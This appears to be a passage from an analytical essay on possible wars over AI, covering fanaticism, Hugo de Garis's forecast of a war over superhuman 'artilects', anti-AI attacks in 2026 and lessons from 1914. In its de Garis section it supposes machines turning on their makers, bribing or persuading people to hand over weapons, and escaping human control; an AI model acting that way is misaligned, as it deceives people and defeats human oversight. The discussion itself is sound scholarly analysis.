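Hong Xiuquan, a Chinese schoolteacher who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations, came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus and that God had told him to rid the world of demons. His followers came to count the Manchus, the ethnic group of the ruling Qing dynasty, among these demons, and rose against the dynasty in 1850 and 1851. The rebels captured Nanjing in 1853, slaughtered its Manchu inhabitants and made the city their capital. Qing forces retook it in 1864. Althaus and colleagues estimate that more than twenty million people died, about half of them from direct violence.

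The rebellion fits the triad well, but Hong's visions were not its only cause. Many early followers were Hakka, a minority that was fighting its neighbours over land, and Britain had recently defeated the Qing dynasty in the First Opium War. Hong's religion united people with local grievances in one army, under a leader who could hardly share power with rulers he considered demons. Qing forces also killed huge numbers of people, so the fanatics were responsible for only part of the war's death toll.

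Nazi ideology is more clearly a cause of the Second World War in Europe. Hitler wanted land in the east for German settlers, regarded Slavs as inferior and saw Jews as a mortal enemy. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its planners expected to starve millions of people, and special units began shooting Jews behind the front. No agreement about borders could have satisfied these aims for long.

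Yet ideology is a poor guide to who fought on which side. Hitler and Stalin divided Poland in 1939, and Britain and the United States later became Stalin's allies. Ideology does not fully explain the timing either. Hitler wanted a war of conquest because of his beliefs, but he risked one in 1939 partly because Germany had rearmed early and he expected its advantage to shrink as Britain and France caught up.

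### Experiments on sacred values

Althaus and colleagues regard sacred values as almost a defining feature of fanaticism, and they rely on psychological research into how people defend them. In a 2000 study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a child's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the child after long deliberation than if he did so at once. But when he had to choose between two children, they admired him more for deliberating. Weighing a life against money at all offended them. A leader who agrees to discuss a sacred matter may therefore lose support before conceding anything.

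Ginges, Atran and colleagues found a similar reaction in a real conflict. In their experiments, described earlier, adding a material benefit to a peace deal increased support for violence. The participants were Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. None of them was responsible for ending a war, but the results suggest that offering compensation can do harm.

Atran and Ginges use the term "devoted actors" for people willing to kill and die because their sacred values have fused with their group identity. In 2017 Ángel Gómez, Atran and colleagues reported interviews with men fighting against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq, along with online studies in Spain. The people most willing to make sacrifices would put their values ahead of their families, and cared more about a group's spiritual strength than its material strength. An enemy that counted only troops and weapons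 could easily underestimate how hard such people would fight.

But sacred values are less rigid than their holders claim. Tetlock and colleagues found that many opponents of selling human organs dropped their objection once they learned that sales would save lives and that the poor would have protection. Negotiators can sometimes soften opposition in the same way, by presenting a deal as a choice between two sacred things, such as land and the lives of one's own people. This supports Fearon's doubt that disputes are ever truly indivisible.

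### Does fanaticism make war more likely?

Althaus and colleagues take five causes of war mainly from Fearon and Blattman: misperception, sacred values, unaccountable leaders, private information and commitment problems. They argue that fanaticism worsens all except private information, though their examples support this better for some causes than for others.

Fanatics may overestimate their chances because they think God or history is on their side. ISIS began its campaign for a caliphate in 2014 with perhaps $2 billion and tens of thousands of fighters, and soon faced a coalition that included the United States. But it had some reason for confidence, because a much larger Iraqi force had fled from it at Mosul before American air strikes began. Althaus and colleagues also cite Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and several Japanese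 leaders doubted that they could win a long war. Japan attacked partly because its leaders expected it to grow weaker if it waited, so the case is closer to preventive war than to overconfidence.

Althaus and colleagues give as an example of a sacred value the hill in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount, where the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands. A Jewish extremist murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, and Muslim extremists murdered the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, after both leaders had made concessions for peace. Another example is Japan in 1945, whose government refused to surrender even after it had lost its fleet and the United States had burned its cities and destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Althaus and colleagues say that it took a second bomb to make Japan surrender.

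Fanaticism prolonged the war with Japan, but even Japan's government was willing to bargain over surrender. Its leaders had hoped that the Soviet Union would mediate, and the Soviet declaration of war ended that hope the day before the second atomic bomb fell. The six men on the supreme war council then split evenly. Three would surrender if Japan could keep its emperor, while the other three also wanted to limit the occupation, disarm their own troops and try their own war criminals. The emperor sided with those who asked for less, and the Americans let him keep his throne under their authority. Historians still disagree about whether the bomb or the Soviet attack mattered more.

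Fanatics also tend to set up dictatorships, whose leaders suffer little of the harm of war. Althaus and colleagues add that democracies rarely fight each other, though they find only weak evidence that democracies are more peaceful overall. They think the problem is worse when ordinary people also want to fight, as did the tens of thousands of volunteers who travelled from over eighty countries to join ISIS, because holding leaders accountable would not help. In the earlier example, where two sides dispute a prize worth 100, A would accept as little as 45 to avoid war. If A's people valued the fight itself at 35, they would hold out for 80, but B would concede no more than 75.

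On commitment problems, Althaus and colleagues suggest that people believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises. Someone who thinks you are evil may well kill you if you refuse to help him, but he might not reward you for helping. They cite the Winter War of 1939, which began after Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. The example comes from Fearon, who explains it without mentioning fanaticism. Finland would have had the same fear of any powerful neighbour that the islands made stronger. Finland also kept its independence and elected government when it made peace with Stalin in 1944, after a second war.

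Their other example is the non-aggression pact that Hitler signed with Stalin in August 1939 and broke in June 1941. It shows that a fanatic's promise can be worthless. But in a commitment problem, war starts because one side does not trust the other's promises, whereas Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to attack. He seems to have trusted Hitler too much, or at least to have thought he had more time.

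Althaus and colleagues may be too quick to set private information aside. In 1938 Hitler assured the British that the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia was his last territorial demand in Europe. If his aims had been that limited, the Munich agreement, which gave him the territory, might have kept the peace. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could not be sure whether Hitler was an ordinary nationalist or a fanatic, and Hitler had every reason to hide which he was. Governments judging the intentions of a rival building powerful AI could face the same difficulty.

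### Fanatics with advanced AI

Until now, fanatics who wanted to kill millions have needed a state whose officials and soldiers would obey them. Althaus and colleagues fear that AI could remove this need. A few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain enormous power with little help from anyone else.

Fanatics might first use AI to seize a government. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of Iran's revolution all came to power by force, and Althaus and colleagues think fanatics are good at this because they accept great sacrifices and have few scruples. AI could also let plotters rely on manipulation instead of violence, which would help non-fanatics too. The researchers concede that fanatics may be only somewhat more likely to attempt a coup, and they worry mostly about what fanatics would do afterwards.

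Progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, would not remove this danger. An AI that faithfully served Stalin would presumably have helped him with his purges. Some researchers hope that an AI could act on what its owner would want after learning more and reflecting carefully. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would moderate a fanatic, who may wish to become more devout rather than better informed. Giving the AI written principles would help only if reasonable people chose them.

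In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus had already warned that fanatics might use future technology to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, a group that could include most of humanity. To find out whether anyone wants this, he and his colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 whose answers passed their checks. They counted people who agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the right length of punishment, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. These people made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Althaus and his colleagues warn that such answers are unreliable. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the checks, and many people may just have been expressing disapproval of evil.

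Once in power, a fanatical regime with advanced AI might be almost impossible to remove. Althaus and colleagues note that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, the communists who governed Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. AI could make surveillance so thorough that no opposition could organise, and medical advances might keep a dictator alive indefinitely. If new weapons favoured defence, foreign armies could not intervene either. Althaus and colleagues therefore think it plausible that fanatics could hold a small part of the world permanently, even if they never conquered the rest.

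The historical record shows that fanatics with nearly total power have killed millions, but the argument's claims about small groups and permanent rule depend on what AI will be able to do. The argument is more about oppression than war, though a war could start if other countries attacked a regime they considered fanatical to stop it from making itself invulnerable. Althaus and colleagues warn that trying to disempower fanatics at all costs could itself cause conflict.

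### Why fanatics may lose

Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world. The three authoritarian states they consider clearly fanatical, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of world output, and the leading AI companies are mostly American. Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies, since they tend to see other fanatics as enemies and moderates as corrupt.

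Dogmatism also leads to damaging mistakes. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom then worked for Germany's enemies, and their contempt for "Jewish physics" hampered the German nuclear programme. ISIS wasted resources defending Dabiq, a town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. If such errors add up, fanatics will be in a worse position the later AGI arrives.

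Fanatical regimes have sometimes avoided this penalty by letting their engineers think freely about weapons while suppressing independent thought on other subjects. Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, partly with stolen designs. A regime could likewise steal a finished AI model from a more open society. Althaus and colleagues therefore want better security at AI companies and tighter control of the chips needed to train advanced systems.

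### Fanaticism or unequal power

One reader objected in the LessWrong comments that people commit atrocities without much ideology. He wrote that a magic wand that cured fanaticism might prevent the next Hitler, but not the next Genghis Khan, who wanted an empire and did not need to think his enemies evil. An author replied that preventing the next Hitler would be very valuable, and that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had chosen him to rule. The reader pointed out that the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. He compared ideology to a small man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him.

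The reader's own explanation was that the Mongols and the European colonisers acted as they did because their victims were too weak to stop them. The author answered that rough equality of power makes costly wars more likely, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant, were among the most peaceful for both interstate wars and mass atrocities. The claim about atrocities is doubtful, because those years include the Rwandan genocide and the wars in Congo, in which millions died, mostly from hunger and disease.

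Fearon's model suggests that both are partly right. If two sides know their chances of winning, and the losses they expect from war stay the same, unequal strength changes who gets the better deal but does not narrow the range of deals that both prefer to war. So inequality alone need not cause a war between them. But it can let the stronger side kill with almost no losses of its own, because its victims cannot fight back. The reader concluded that nobody should rely on the good values of whoever controls a powerful AI, because those values could change. He would prefer to spread power widely enough that others could resist.

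## A war over whether to build superhuman AI

In the conflicts described so far, people fought over God, race, land or property. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who spent years trying to build artificial brains, expects a war over a technology. He predicts that humanity will split over whether to create machines far more intelligent than people, and that late this century the two sides will fight a war that kills billions.

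### From the atomic bomb to the artilect

De Garis first described this war in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in 1989. "Artilect", short for artificial intellect, is his word for a machine of vastly superhuman intelligence. He drew an analogy to the discovery in the 1930s that the uranium atom could be split. He says very few physicists at the time thought hard about what a nuclear war would mean, and he wanted AI researchers to think about the consequences of their own work sooner. He considered artilects more dangerous than nuclear bombs in one respect, because an artilect could redesign itself and turn against its makers, while a bomb is stupid and controlled by people.

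De Garis's essay gets the history only partly right. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and took steps to keep his patent on it secret. In early 1939 he asked colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany make a bomb. A French team published anyway, and Szilard then helped persuade the American government to take up the research. So some physicists did foresee the danger, and their fear of a rival led them to build the weapon. This supports de Garis's prediction that armed forces will keep developing artilects in case the other side makes smarter "soldier robots". He thought only a world government could enforce a ban.

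### Why de Garis sees no compromise

De Garis developed the forecast in a 2001 book draft and a later paper, both titled *The Artilect War*. He calls the people who want to build artilects Cosmists. They see the project as humanity's destiny and almost as a religion. The Terrans oppose it because artilects might decide to exterminate humanity. A third group, the Cyborgs (or Cyborgists), want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. De Garis says he is a Cosmist at heart, but he warns the public as a Terran would.

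De Garis thinks the Terrans could not accept even a small risk, because nobody could measure it. He expects engineers to produce artilects by a kind of artificial evolution, making random changes and keeping whatever works, so even the makers would not understand the result. Testing an artilect in a factory would itself be dangerous. In 1989 he suggested that the Cosmists might move to a distant planet, but he recognized that their artilects could come back. The Cosmists value one artilect more than trillions of human beings and would see a ban as the killing of a god, so both sides would hold sacred values.

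Some of de Garis's readers hoped that the Cyborgs would reconcile the two sides, since people who had merged with machines would have nothing to fear from them. He replies that this would work only if everybody changed at the same speed. He imagines a mother who adds a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. Only about a trillionth of the child's thinking would then be human, and Terrans would regard the child as an artilect in disguise.

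The two sides could bargain over a limit on machine intelligence, including how high to set it, when to raise it and what evidence to demand first. De Garis writes that people can either build artilects or not, but his own story includes a legal limit of this kind, and in 2001 he thought it too early to stop research. As in Goldstein's dispute over self-improvement, sudden leaps in capability could wreck such a bargain. But de Garis doubts that machines will leap ahead within about fifty years. If he is wrong, he concedes, they could escape human control in seconds and the debate would become irrelevant. The war he describes therefore requires progress slow enough for both sides to organise and arm, which would also give them time to negotiate.

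### The Terrans' first strike

In the 2001 draft, the trouble begins when people notice that their household robots are getting smarter every year. Terran extremists sabotage AI companies and kill their leaders. Then there is a disaster, such as a robot poisoning its owners or military machines getting out of control. The United Nations tries to ban further progress, and countries that depend on the industry resist for a while before giving in. The Cosmists secretly move to an asteroid, posing as miners or a religious order, and build artilects and weapons there until the Terrans find out. In the later paper, the Terrans seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists. De Garis offers the 2001 version only as a sample scenario and thinks many other routes would also end in a major war.

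In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans strike first because they expect their chances of winning to fall. He writes that they would have about an even chance against human Cosmists but none against advanced artilects. The Cosmists foresee this, so they arm in advance. De Garis expects the Terrans to justify the attack by weighing a few million Cosmist deaths against the survival of billions of people.

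That comparison works only if the war stays small. Suppose that eight billion people are alive and that a strike killing five million would certainly prevent artilects. The strike would save lives on average if artilects had more than a 1 in 1,600 chance of exterminating humanity. If the strike instead started a war that killed four billion, the chance would have to be above one in two. De Garis predicts a war that would kill billions, so Terrans who believed his forecast would have a strong reason not to attack. They might still attack if they expected a quick victory, or if they thought, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of nearly everyone because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

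### How he arrives at billions of deaths

De Garis calls a war with billions of dead "gigadeath", and he gets the number from a graph. He puts the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, in the First World War at 20 million and in the Second at 50 to 100 million, and extends the trend to the end of this century. He gives no formula, but his figures grow by a factor of 50 to 100 between 1815 and 1945. At that rate, a war in 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people, and the higher figure is about twice the world's present population.

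The result depends heavily on the death toll used for the Napoleonic Wars, which historians usually put at several million. If the toll was 5 million, the same method gives between 650 million and 2.8 billion deaths for 2090. De Garis also omits the Taiping Rebellion, which Althaus and colleagues estimate killed about as many people as he gives for the First World War. No war since 1945 has killed more than about five million people. If he excluded these later wars as not major, his trend would consist of three wars that he chose because they were so deadly, which is selection on the outcome.

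Statisticians who have studied much longer lists of wars do not find the steady rise he assumes. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, analyses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The larger wars roughly follow a power law, in which most events are fairly small, a few are gigantic and no size is typical. By his estimate, wars at least ten times deadlier are only about 3.4 times rarer. Chance alone could therefore produce two world wars close together, followed by a long quiet period. Clauset found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be convincing evidence that the pattern of wars had changed.

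Clauset also used this model to estimate the time until a war with a billion battle deaths. The median was about 1,300 years, with a range from under 400 to more than 11,000. This does not directly test de Garis's forecast, because Clauset left out civil wars and civilian deaths, and a war between Cosmists and Terrans might be fought largely within countries and kill mostly civilians.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly found no good evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate over the past two centuries. He wrote the book largely to refute people who think war is dying out. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) adjusted death tolls from the past two thousand years to today's population and found no trend in how often large wars occur. They also warned that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger, perhaps threefold,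 because the rare, enormous wars that would raise the average may not have happened yet.

A war with billions of dead is possible, but the date of a war is little help in predicting its size. Modern weapons are a better reason to take gigadeath seriously. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people, although other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. That danger exists whatever the two countries fight about. A conflict over AI would become as deadly only if it set nuclear powers against each other, whereas de Garis's camps divide people within every country.

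### Religion and science fiction

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which discusses de Garis, the religion scholar Robert Geraci argues that several well-known robotics and AI writers have adopted the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which good and evil struggle until a new world replaces this one and the saved receive perfect bodies. De Garis's own words support this argument, since he describes his "religious awe" at the thought of building godlike creatures and calls Cosmism a scientist's religion. A forecast with religious roots can still be correct, but Geraci's reading may explain why de Garis leaves so little room for people in the middle, since an apocalypse usually has only two sides.

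De Garis's 2001 draft includes letters from others in the field who thought the war belonged in fiction. One, who counted himself among the Cosmists, compared the idea to bad science fiction such as the *Terminator* films and said people should treat artilects with respect. Another, who had written AI software for years, saw nothing to fear as long as nobody gave the machines weapons. De Garis answers that a clever machine could bribe or persuade people to hand weapons over. That is a fair reply about the danger from machines, but it does not show that humans would fight each other over whether to build them. He also had a motive to choose the most dramatic version of the scenario, because he wanted to frighten people into a debate and had helped found a film company, Artilect Productions.

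### The Luddites

The Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machinery in 1811, are the best-known violent movement against machines. The journalist Brian Merchant compares them with opponents of today's technology companies in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). Most Luddites did not object to machines in general. Knitters in Nottinghamshire smashed the frames of employers who cut wages, hired untrained workers or made shoddy stockings, and often left other frames alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

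The violence grew in 1812. In April, at Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, the owner and his guards fired on a crowd of attackers and fatally wounded two. Later that month, Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York. The movement soon faded, apart from scattered attacks over the next few years.

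De Garis predicts that a conflict over AI will also begin with sabotage and the killing of company heads. In England, the Luddites' violence went no further. They had no army or political power, and the state sided firmly with the mill owners. They also wanted things an employer could grant, such as better pay. To fight a war, Terrans would need to win over a government or part of an army, which the Luddites never came close to doing.

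### Abolition and the rights of AI systems

People might also fight over how to treat AI systems that already exist. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has warned of "social ruptures" between people who believe that some AI systems have feelings and people who do not. The believers would see the others as cruel, and the others would see the believers as deluded. In *AI Rights Will Divide Us* (2024), the psychologist Lucius Caviola argues that such a split is likely because the evidence about AI feelings will stay unclear while people form attachments to AI systems and companies profit from owning them.

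The American Civil War is the gravest precedent for a dispute over who has rights. In 1860 the United States held about four million people in slavery, and their market value exceeded the country's investment in factories and railways. Abraham Lincoln promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed. Southern leaders did not trust the promise to last, because they expected free states to multiply and eventually outvote them. Their states began to secede soon after he won the presidency, and the war that followed killed about 700,000 people. The moral dispute created the stakes, but the war arose largely from a commitment problem.

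Britain and Brazil abolished slavery without a civil war. In 1833 the British parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in its colonies, and Brazil ended slavery by an act of parliament in 1888. The American case was so dangerous because slaveholding was concentrated in one region, whose states had their own governments and militias. People who disagree about the moral status of AI are not separated by region in this way, but they could be if some countries recognised AI rights and others refused.

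The comparison also has a moral limit. Enslaved people were plainly human beings, and their owners had to ignore what they could see and hear. Someone who denies that a computer program can suffer may be honestly mistaken, or may be right. The dispute over whether AI systems can suffer also doesn't match de Garis's camps. A person who worries that they could suffer may want companies to stop building them, and would then side with the Terrans.

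### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

De Garis used to ask his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the audiences usually split about evenly, which made him more pessimistic about the war he predicted. People who choose to attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, and recent polls of Americans are closer to his original estimate. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a survey about superhuman AI the same year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said it should not be built until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, or should never be built, and 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

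A war between two mass movements is less likely if most of the public is on one side. De Garis thought most people would eventually side with the Terrans, who oppose building superhuman AI. If they do, they can vote for restrictions, and the danger would then come from a small group of builders with money, government support or weapons.

The phrase "Butlerian Jihad" has become a slogan for opposition to AI. It comes from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humans destroy every thinking machine. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* points out that Herbert's rebels mainly feared the people who controlled the machines, whereas de Garis's Terrans fear the machines themselves. People who use the phrase often mean something mild. Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, answers yes but suggests shunning generative AI. *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* (2026),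 an episode of the CounterVortex podcast, welcomes the protests against AI but criticises some other responses as desperate and counterproductive.

### Attacks and protests

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord, may have meant the phrase literally. Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 he threw a petrol bomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that he carried a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

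De Garis predicted attacks on the heads of AI companies, and the motive in this case, fear of human extinction, is a Terran one. But the evidence so far points to an isolated act. McBryde notes that the suspect's parents described a mental health crisis, though Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel. The suspect has pleaded not guilty.

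Four days before that attack, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined both attacks in a study summarised in Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). The think tank counts both as terrorism and thinks opposition to AI could inspire more. But nobody died in either attack, and the researchers found neither a link between the attackers nor an organised campaign.

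Threats are far more common than attacks. A CNN investigation, cited in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, found that American police received more than 100 calls about threats connected with data centres over the past year. Hardly any led to violence. But officials in Colorado warned that hostility to technology gives anarchists, environmental extremists and white supremacists a common cause.

The main protest groups reject violence. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, condemned the attack on Altman's home. The suspect had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server, and The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him after he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI argues that frightened people are more likely to attack alone if they have no peaceful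 way to be heard. Some protesters break the law without hurting anyone. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them, as Wilkins describes in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026).

Peaceful opposition has also been winning. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) cites figures from the monitoring group Data Center Watch showing that local opponents blocked or delayed 75 American data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. More than 300 towns, cities and counties have banned data centres or suspended their construction. A congressional committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for the electricity grid upgrades they need. People who get results this way have less reason to turn to sabotage, though stopping one data centre does little to reassure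 someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction.

### Builders who want to slow down

De Garis's camps fit least well inside the AI companies. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three kept building AI. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Altman wrote after the attack that fear of AI was justified, and that he asked people to tone down their rhetoric. In October 2025 an OpenAI employee signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and the public wants it. Someone who signs that call sides with the Terrans for now but might side with the Cosmists if those conditions are met.

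De Garis himself built artificial brains while warning against them. A Terran army would struggle to decide whether such people were enemies. A compromise is at least conceivable, because these people disagree with other builders more about timing and evidence than about whether superhuman machines should ever exist.

Divisions like these can harden, however. Until the early 1850s, both of the main American parties had voters in the North and the South, so their leaders had a reason to compromise over slavery. Then the Whig party collapsed, and the Republicans who replaced it had almost no support in the South. Opposition to AI in the United States still crosses party lines, from the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon on the right.

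## The First World War and the proxy wars of the Cold War

Unlike the camps in de Garis's forecast, the governments competing over AI have armies. Writers who fear a war between those governments often cite 1914, when an assassination in Sarajevo led within six weeks to a war among most of the great powers.

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb student, shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and decided to crush it, and Germany promised its support. Russia mobilised its army to protect Serbia. Germany declared war on Russia and its ally France, then marched through Belgium, and Britain joined the war against Germany. About ten million soldiers died before the war ended in 1918.

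Forecasters draw different lessons from the outbreak of the First World War. Some blame the arms race between Britain and Germany, and others blame the alliances that turned a quarrel over Serbia into a world war. Still others think leaders expected a short war and were afraid of moving second. Kissinger told The Economist in 2023 that the United States and China were in a classic pre-1914 situation, in which any disturbance could end in catastrophe. He thought AI left them only five to ten years to find a way to live together.

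### The naval race

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain's. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships nearly obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany a chance to compete from an almost equal position. In 1909 British officials feared that Germany was secretly building ships faster than it had announced. The government had planned four new ships that year but ordered eight. The German fleet then grew more slowly than the officials had feared.

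The competition between the United States and China over AI resembles the naval race before the First World War in some ways. Each side invests partly because the other does, and a new generation of models can wipe out an earlier lead. But outsiders can hardly observe a rival's AI capabilities, whereas a naval attaché could count hulls in a shipyard. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a rival's economic as well as military secrets. Battleships had no civilian use, which helped the main naval powers agree on limits in 1922.

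Two other contributors to that volume disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, so a fast and open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. The scare of 1909 supports Kreps's concern about ambiguity, but it offers no evidence that building faster would have reduced the alarm.

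The Anglo-German naval race is a poor explanation of the First World War. By 1912 Germany was losing the race and had begun moving money to its army, and the war broke out two years later over the Balkans. The race contributed indirectly by pushing Britain closer to France and Russia.

Statistical studies of arms races give mixed results. Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that occurred during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. But Wallace counted each world war many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. When Paul Diehl (1983) corrected for this and measured arms races differently, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war. Susan Sample later found a link between arms races and war before the Second World War, but little evidence of one afterwards.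 Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because countries also arm when they already expect to fight.

### A short war and the fear of moving second

Germany's Schlieffen Plan was to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, whose army would take longer to assemble. The plan could work only if Germany attacked almost as soon as Russia mobilised. Russian leaders could see mobilising as a precaution, but German generals thought every day of waiting made defeat more likely. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that changing the plan was impossible.

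Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* attributes many wars to an aggressor's belief that new technology would bring a quick victory. Its later examples include Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It argues that AI could encourage the same belief by seeming to offer a way to kill a rival's leaders or paralyse its command before it could respond. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), Arquilla judges that air power failed in the recent war on Iran even with AI's help.

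Most of the wars on the Brookings list went worse than the side that started them expected. Like Goldstein's list of power shifts, the Brookings list leaves out counterexamples, such as Israel's quick victory in 1967, so it cannot show how often new technology leads to overconfidence.

Germany in 1914 may not be a good example of leaders under the illusion that a war would be short. Moltke had warned the Kaiser in 1905 that the next war would be long and exhausting. The political scientist Keir Lieber (2007) uses such evidence to argue that German leaders did not share this illusion. Other scholars reply that the leaders gambled on a quick victory because they doubted they could win a long war. If so, better information about how destructive the war would be might not have stopped them.

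The fear of moving second is easier to apply to AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that military AI may push leaders to react faster, which could increase the risk of errors that lead to nuclear escalation. In 1914 a telegram could still arrive in time to change a decision, but two automated systems might respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene.

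Whether governments would accept that danger depends partly on how safe they feel. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, nuclear-armed states that are confident they could retaliate after an attack are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. No power in 1914 had that assurance. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that researchers have not tested claims about AI and escalation, and have explored them only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames.

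### Accident or choice

The lesson forecasters should take from 1914 depends on whether anyone wanted the war. Between the world wars, many people came to believe that Europe had stumbled into it. The historian Fritz Fischer overturned this view in Germany with a 1961 book arguing that German leaders had accepted, and even sought, a general war to dominate Europe. At a meeting in December 1912, Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". On 5 and 6 July 1914, more than three weeks before the fighting began, German leaders promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support.

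Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility for the war more widely, among leaders in several capitals who took risks without understanding how their rivals would respond. German leaders hoped that Britain would stay neutral, for example, and the British foreign secretary did not clearly warn them against counting on this until 29 July. Most historians still give Germany and Austria-Hungary a large share of the blame, but they disagree about how far those governments intended a war of that size.

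The lesson of the First World War for AI depends on why the war began. If it was an accident, governments could reduce the risk of a war over AI by communicating better and allowing more time to decide. But a hotline would have done little good if German leaders chose war because they thought Russia would soon be too strong to fight. A Gizmodo article on a RAND study of AI and nuclear war uses 1914 as an example of this preventive motive.

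The alliances were also less automatic than is often assumed. Italy was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the other side in 1915. Russia had no treaty obliging it to fight for Serbia. The same great powers, with much the same alliances, had got through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and two Balkan wars in 1912 and 1913 without fighting each other. A forecaster using that record in early 1914 would have had good reason to expect peace.

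### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, treats 1914 as one example of a pattern he calls the Thucydides Trap. He named it after the Greek historian who wrote that Athens' growing power, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. For *Destined for War* (2017), Allison and his team looked for every case in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. They relied on leading historians to decide which powers were rising or ruling, and used a common academic threshold for war of 1,000 battle deaths in a year. They found sixteen cases and counted twelve (75%) as ending in war.

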